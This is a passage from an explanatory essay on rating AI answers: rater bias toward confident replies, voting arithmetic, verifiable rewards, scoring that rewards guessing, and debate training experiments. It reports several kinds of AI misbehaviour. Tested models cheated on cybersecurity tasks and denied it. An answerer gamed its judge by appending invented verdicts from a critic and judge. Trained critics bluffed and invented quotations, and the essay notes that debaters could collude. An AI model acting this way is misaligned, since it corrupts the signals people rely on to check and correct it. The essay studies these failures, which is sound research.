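The crowdworkers thought the assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked only a sample. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why the crowdworkers missed so many errors in the other answers.

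The instructions told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent under three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Few people could check many facts in that time. The answers came from 2023 models, but the bias has persisted. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes reward models as inheriting annotators' preference for confident, fluent answers, and the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still penalised hedging.

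### What expertise, time and numbers buy

Having raters look for specific errors before giving an overall score takes little extra effort, and when Hosking and colleagues tried it, the scores reflected nearly every kind of error more closely. They also recommend using trained raters who have an incentive to be accurate, and carefully combining several people's judgments.

Combining verdicts helps only if each rater is right more often than wrong. Suppose that eleven people judge whether a statement is true, that each has a probability p of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least six of them are:

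P(majority right) = sum over k = 6, …, 11 of C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of eleven. The formula gives the earlier figures of about 75% when p is 0.6 and about 25% when p is 0.4. When p is 0.4, a developer would do better to ask one person.

In practice, people know more about some questions than others. Suppose that each rater is right 70% of the time on three-quarters of the questions, and only 30% of the time on the rest, which concern popular myths. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but a panel of such raters does worse than the formula predicts for p = 0.6:

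| Raters | Each right 60% of the time on every question | Each right 40% of the time on every question | Each right 70% of the time on most questions, 30% on myths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 71% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 75% |

With 101 raters, the panel in the last column gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every myth wrong. Its accuracy levels off at 75%, and adding another thousand raters would not raise it. Nobody could identify the myths from the votes either, because the raters split about 70 to 30 on both kinds of question.

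Larger panels of raters also help approval training less than one might expect. Strong optimisation already works like a majority vote, so it reduces random errors but amplifies those that most raters share. People who read the same website or find the same polished sentence convincing tend to make the same mistakes, even in a large panel.

Access to a good source can correct errors that extra votes can't. A single rater who looks up each claim and is right 90% of the time, even about myths, would be right more often than the panel in the last column, whatever the panel's size. Access to good sources is a better reason to pay for time and expertise than a general belief that experts are careful. A pharmacist knows which reference book gives the dose and can look it up in a few minutes. Everyone who consults the book will share any mistake in it, but its editors will usually have checked the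 dose more thoroughly than a rater could.

Experts have less to consult when they judge whether research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that a Claude model had written. Four researchers scored each group of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, their preferences between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the figure was 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence. Some researchers had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal.

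Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the pair she had not talked to, so the rise in agreement after the discussions and the confidence filter can't be explained only by one partner giving in to the other. They then kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which raised estimated agreement to 77%. Part of the total increase came from leaving out comparisons the researchers were unsure about, so the 77% describes agreement among experts on cases they found fairly clear. It doesn't measure whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

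### Models as raters

A model costs far less than an expert and can read a long proposal in seconds. But in the same study, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the experts preferred in only 60% of the 92 comparisons. Nearly all the others scored within two standard deviations of chance, including some that lead on general tests of ability. With so few comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

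The models' errors may favour particular faults. A judge that guessed at random would not do this, though it would teach an answerer little. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answered the same question, models paid too much attention to how directly each one answered it. Fable 5 matched the experts more often when the proposals answered different questions, agreeing with them 69% of the time on 74 such pairs. If a developer used such a judge to train a model to write proposals, the model could gain reward by restating the question prominently, whether or not the research would work.

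*TASTE* treats experts' preferences as the right answers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses the results of experiments instead. Models work on eight research problems, repeatedly designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. A model counts as twice as efficient as an expert if it reaches the expert's score with half as much computing. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. These results are compatible with the poor scores on *TASTE*, because choosing a research project is a different skill from carrying one out. But a developer can train a model directly on results like these, without asking anyone which experiment looked promising.

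### What verifiable rewards achieve and what they leave out

A verifiable reward takes the reader's impression out of the verdict. Its reliability depends on the check:

| Check | What earns the reward | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The final answer matches one written in advance | The reference is wrong, or the model reached the right answer by bad reasoning |
| Tests of a program | The program gives the expected results | The program fails on cases that the tests omit |
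| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof follows from the rules | The formal statement doesn't express the question people meant to ask |
| Resolved forecast | The forecast fits what later happened | The event takes years to resolve, or a poor forecaster gets lucky |

A reference answer often comes from the same kind of expert a developer might have hired as a rater. But the expert writes it before seeing the model's answer, so the model's confident wording can't sway her.

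Models now do extremely well on many problems that programs can check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says the model has helped solve long-standing open ones. OpenAI credits years of work on several parts of training, so the result doesn't show how much verifiable rewards contributed. Success on checkable problems also doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on its own everyday work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

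Much of what people ask has no answer key. Baig and colleagues give two examples from AI safety: how dangerous future systems will be, and whether a model is deceiving someone, which depends on what the model believes. Historians have the same difficulty when they ask which of several causes of a war mattered most. Many questions can be only partly checked. A reference book can settle the safe dose of a painkiller, but not whether someone should put up with the pain for another week. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that AI could take over many research tasks with measurable results, but that people would still have to decide which measurements are worth improving. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise expect human judgements to keep shaping what developers consider helpful or safe, even if verifiable rewards become more common.

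Models can also cheat on a check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most denied it when asked. By December, some models rarely cheated in a 25-scenario test by Gray Swan, an AI safety organisation. *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下* (何, 2026), a news report from Taiwan, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but over 10% for models from several other companies. The tests differed, so the figures don't measure a decline since July. But cheating varies a good deal between developers' models, and a developer should keep some checks out of training to catch it.

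### Scores that reward guessing

Even a test with a perfect answer key can teach a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models keep inventing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth used a model to grade answers against a rubric, and an admission of ignorance could score lower than an answer with invented facts.

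Their remedy is to state in each question how confident the model should be before answering, and to penalise wrong answers accordingly. If the threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability c of being right then expects to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. On average, it will get 70 right and 30 wrong if it always guesses:

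| Threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Score if it always guesses | Score if it admits what it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −20 | 60 |

Forecasts allow a similar remedy without a threshold. The Brier score is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70% and 0.30 if she says 100%. Her expected penalty is lowest when she reports the probability she believes.

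Kalai and colleagues mainly discuss the tests that developers use to compare models, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward of 1 or 0. Raters who dislike hedging also push a model towards confident answers. A developer who combines their approval with right-or-wrong checks may therefore strengthen this pressure instead of correcting it. Penalties for wrong answers would reduce the pressure, but they can't correct a false belief that the model is sure of.

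Newer models seem to invent facts less often, but the exact rate is uncertain. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, against 12.2% for the previous model. Within hours the company had changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%, and it went on revising them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate.

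### Whether a checker is another peer

Rorty could reply that all of these checks still depend on the judgement of our peers. People wrote the answer keys, chose the tests and agreed on the rules that a proof checker applies. He traced the hardness of facts to a community's earlier agreements, and an answer key is a written agreement of that kind. Someone who finds a mistake in the key has to convince other people before they will change it.

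Rorty would be right about where a checker's authority comes from. But people can agree on a procedure without agreeing on its results. A group of mathematicians may all expect a proof checker to accept a colleague's proof, and the program may still reject a step that doesn't follow. They could throw the program away, but they can't make the step follow by approving of it. Since they settled the rules before the colleague wrote the proof, its style can't influence which rules they chose.

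A follower of Rorty can accept all this and call the checker a better audience because nobody can flatter it. But a trainer would still have to choose between the checker and a hurried reader, and people would still need a reason to accept proof checkers and thermometers but not horoscopes. Part of the reason is that proof checkers and thermometers have passed when people tested them in other ways, which is how Wrenn thought we judge any standard.

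Rorty's reply is stronger when the answer key itself records what peers think. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise sound research ideas, using 1,099 proposals labelled with reviewers' scores from a machine-learning conference. *IdeaTaste* (2026) seems closer to a check against outcomes. Models see the research literature up to 2025 and write proposals, which score well if they resemble what the same research communities published in 2026. But the outcome is what researchers chose to work on, so a proposal better than anything they thought of would score badly. To check for this, the study had experts judge proposals without knowing their source. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so most were probably weak ideas rather than missed opportunities, though this judgement is also the opinion of peers.

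An answerer trained on either of these keys would learn to predict what experts in its field believe, including their mistakes. *TasteVal*'s experiments are less exposed to this problem, because a model earns a high score if its idea works, even if every expert thinks the idea foolish. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight problems and set the criteria for success, but they did not control which experiments met those criteria.

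## Do critique and debate help?

When no experiment or answer key can settle a question, somebody has to judge the answers, but a developer can still change what the judge sees, for example by presenting an answer with the best case against it. The visitor who voted for the wrong cake-pan answer saw a correct reply beside it, but nothing explaining the error in the wrong one. A critic could have given the areas of the two pans, which the visitor could have checked in seconds.

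Critiques make endorsement better evidence of truth only if they reduce endorsement of false answers by a larger proportion than endorsement of true ones. Suppose again that half of an answerer's replies are true and that raters endorse 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, so 60% of endorsed replies are true. If critiques lower those rates to 80% and 20%, the share of endorsed replies that are true rises to 80%. If critiques instead halve both rates, to 45% and 30%, the share stays at 60%.

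In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate each other in front of a judge and rewarding the winner. They assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can pick out the weakest step in an argument, then the weakest part of that step's defence, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. If the assumption holds, training a model to win debates also trains it to give true answers.

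### Early experiments

The first research on critiques used people as judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were also better critics. In 2024 another OpenAI team found that critics helped people catch bugs in model-written code, although the critics sometimes reported bugs that weren't there.

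Debate did less well at first, when short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a long text. Later debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but the advantage shrank when the judge had the text too. Part of the benefit therefore came from debaters giving judges evidence, rather than from judges weighing arguments better. That could still be useful to a rater who has no time to read the document an answer is about.

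These experiments measured how well judges did after reading a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also trained the debaters to win. Judges' accuracy on reading-comprehension questions rose by about four percentage points, whereas an attempt a year earlier had produced no significant gain.

### One model under three rewards

Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether a critic can stop an answerer from learning to fool its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the reward. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself.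 The answerer started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

In one version, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The answerer's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In another version, a critic first read the solution and wrote a short argument against it. If six of the eight votes then favoured the answerer, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The same model acted as answerer and critic, with different instructions, and learned from both roles. In a third version, an answer key replaced the judge. The other two versions used the key only to measure accuracy.

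| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls | 3 |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | Holds | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off | 1 |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues plot the fall but give no figure for it. At the peak, the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain of two percentage points is modest, and the 45% depends on a single run with the key. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it counts several attempts at the same problem as independent. But comparing peaks makes the judge-only version look better than it would in practice, because a developer can find the peak only if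 she has an answer key. Without one, she would probably train past it, which does little harm if accuracy holds but a lot if it falls.

To measure how informative the judge's verdicts were, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts and FN the right ones it rejects. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 60 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is then 0.52. If the answerer learns tricks that make the judge accept 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, its approval rises from 70% to 96% while the coefficient falls to 0.20. In the experiment,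 the coefficient fell steadily with the judge alone and stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

One of the published examples shows what the answerer learned without a critic. During the day a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types from the top. By lunch she has typed letter 8, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The answerer assumed that letter 9 had to be typed next and got 128. But the boss might deliver letter 9 later in the afternoon, or the secretary might have typed it already, and counting these cases gives 704. Below its solution the answerer had added invented reactions, including a critic who can't find flaws and a judge who finds the logic clean, and the real judge accepted the wrong answer.

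By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the answerer's solutions contained impersonations of this kind, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's own assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500. An answerer trained against a critic didn't learn these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

Reward carried over to new problems more fully when a judge supplied it than when the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the answerer can write an invented verdict under any solution, while a method for counting letters helps with few other problems. In a preliminary test, they also had the judge pick the better of two solutions, as raters in approval training usually do. The answerer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

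### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic earns its reward from the same judge as the answerer, so it too can learn to exploit the judge. In early runs with no length limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won almost every debate because the judge was swayed by quantity, and accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins against right and wrong solutions alike, both earn almost no reward, and the answerer has little to learn from.

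Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward for going over. This restored the balance but prevented the critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Its instructions in most runs were to put the truth first and confirm correct solutions, and in one run to give the strongest possible evidence against the solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, under either instruction, because it was rewarded only when the answerer lost. It learned to point out skipped steps, which was useful, and to quibble over details such as whether the problem meant real or complex numbers, which seldom won it a majority.

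The team's shorter account for general readers, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. The critic may lie, which the developers accept because users of the finished model get only the answerer's first reply. They concede that their critic fell short of a good attorney, writing in bold and capitals and demanding that the judge recognise catastrophic flaws. They also warn that debate works only if both sides try to win, since two models could collude to fool the judge.

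Kenton and colleagues also used mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge in an experiment the same year. They report that the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, attacking solutions so aggressively that the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer form of the debate, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and attack it in the final turn, when the answerer could no longer reply.

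The answerer's accuracy still rose. This can happen because training depends on how rewards differ between attempts at a problem. If a pressured judge accepts 30% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution is still three times as likely to be rewarded. Kenton and colleagues think the problems in that experiment were too easy, since the model could already solve and judge most of them before training.

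They also weakened their own judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fifty words. Its verdicts got worse fastest with no critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the answerer could reply to the critique. With that reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the normal judge with only a critic. The arguments did not improve. The critic invented quotations from the solution, and the answerer responded with capital letters and accusations.

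A further test gave only weak support to the premise that lies are hard to defend. The researchers stopped training the answerer and rewarded the critic according to the answer key. Rewarded for labelling solutions as right or wrong, the critic learned to do it well. But knowing which side was right did not make it easy to convince the judge. The critic improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or hard to sway.

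### When a critique adds something

Elasky and colleagues studied the judge's verdicts without training any model on them. In each of five pairings, a stronger model answered programming problems or grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and argued for its answer. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers then added a critic, which could agree or disagree with the answer.

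The judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 for right answers, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its F1 for wrong answers, 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN). A judge that accepts everything therefore gets 0 for the wrong answers, however many answers are right. The table also shows in what share of its correct verdicts the judge worked something out for itself.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
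|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. In the other three, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. A critique needs to make judges reject more wrong answers without rejecting as many more right ones. With simpler instructions to the judge, the gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points, so the size of these effects depends on how the instructions are worded.

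Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give a different explanation in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary they rewrote in June 2026, where they say the judge has to be above some threshold of ability. The programming results also fit this explanation, since the two judges that gained nothing could solve 59% and 52% of the problems themselves, compared with 65% for the one that gained. Five pairings are too few to separate these explanations.

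A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further exchanges changed few verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that the answerer's reply was valuable to their handicapped judge. The two findings may be compatible, because a reply helps more once the critic has learned to bluff in training.

All of these tasks have answers that a capable judge can test. For example, the judge can check whether a program fails on an empty list by tracing what the program does with one. If a critic objects that a historian has exaggerated one cause of a war, the judge can only compare the objection with what it already believes. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to recognise persuasive nonsense in subjects like history, and they have not yet tested debate training there.

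### People who read a debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 judgements by people recruited online. Each person saw two statements about an unfamiliar subject, one true and one false, and chose which they thought was true. The person then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some people questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements.

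| What people did between their two answers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate; majority vote in small groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate; vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The people in the top row began below the 50% accuracy expected from random guessing, partly by design, since about half of the participants held a false belief about the general subject. If they had dropped their answers after the debate and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%, and that rise alone would account for more than half of the reported gain. The percentages fit a group of 92, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after. If 92 people guessed at random, at least 53 would be right about 9% of the time.

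A larger sample gives better evidence. Other participants read a debate in the same way before discussing it with a group. Carro and colleagues pooled everyone's answers from before the discussions, and 61.3% were right. With more than 200 people, that result is unlikely to be luck. Debate helped these readers, but more than a third still answered incorrectly.

The comparison with a single advocate is less secure. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. The advocate was also a weak baseline because it had to defend the false statement half the time, so anyone who always believed it would have scored 50%. Ordinary approval training doesn't assign the answerer false statements to defend, though its answers may still be wrong.

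The researchers got the voting figures by sorting the same people into groups afterwards. If three people are each right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 66% of the time, so the results are close to what majority voting should give. The percentages are consistent with 72 groups, of which 45 were right by simple majority and 47 when votes were weighted by confidence. A difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting matters. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after.

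The choice of topics limits what a developer can learn from these results. Carro and colleagues picked ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The questions are obscure but simple, and a reader can answer one after learning a single fact, so the results may not carry over to judging a long proof or a research plan.

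Model judges had mixed results on the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop that chance does not explain. Several others hardly changed. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training text, so they had less to learn from the debates and could still be persuaded to give up a right answer.

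### Hearing the other side

For Rorty, good peers are willing to hear the other side. Debate training still leaves the verdict to an audience, but it presents the other side to the judge. The critic can ask for reasons, which an ordinary rater can't, and in the longer versions of debate the answerer has to reply. An answerer that doesn't answer a good objection loses reward, much as a speaker who ignores a disagreement is blamed under Price's norm of truth.

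The debaters are poor Rortyan inquirers, since neither can gain by being persuaded. Their exchange is more like a trial than a seminar, and only the judge has to keep an open mind. Rorty gave no rule against winning agreement by tricks, but the word limit is a small rule of that kind. The researchers at Google DeepMind could see that they needed it because they had an answer key, which showed that accuracy collapsed while the critic won.

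A judge who has heard an objection gives better evidence of truth, but the judge's approval is still only evidence. Approval rose further for the answerer trained without a critic, so if approval were the measure of truth, that answerer would have been the more truthful one. But it did worse at mathematics when graded against the answer key. Rorty could call the judge who hears a critic a better audience, but the researchers needed the answer key to find that out.

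Debate is least useful when everyone involved makes the same mistake. Google DeepMind used one model as both answerer and critic, so the critic may well overlook an error that comes from a shared belief. A shared error can also do harm. If the judge believes that people use only 10% of their brains and the answerer correctly denies it, the critic can win by repeating what the judge already thinks.

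To create shared errors, Carro and colleagues told some model judges to hold a false belief about a subject and others to hold the true one. The same arguments then pushed each group further towards the belief it already held. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, reading a debate raised the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 91.2% to 97.1% and lowered that of judges with the false belief from 10.9% to 3.9%. The judges may have been partly following their instructions instead of weighing the debate, though the instructions also told them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

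When the panels discussed the debate, judges tended to join the majority, right or wrong. Judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, each with an invented personality, where lone judges gave up a right answer 18.7% of the time and corrected a wrong one 25.8% of the time. The experiment can't show whether the models or the personalities made the difference, but it suggests that developers gain more from judges who err in different ways than from extra copies of the same judge.

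In the main experiment, one of the two debaters always defended the true statement, however wrong the reader was at first, but a developer can't guarantee that. If the answerer, the critic and the judge all treat the myth about the brain as true, none of them will argue against it, and the correction has to come from outside the debate, for instance from someone who has looked at a brain scan.
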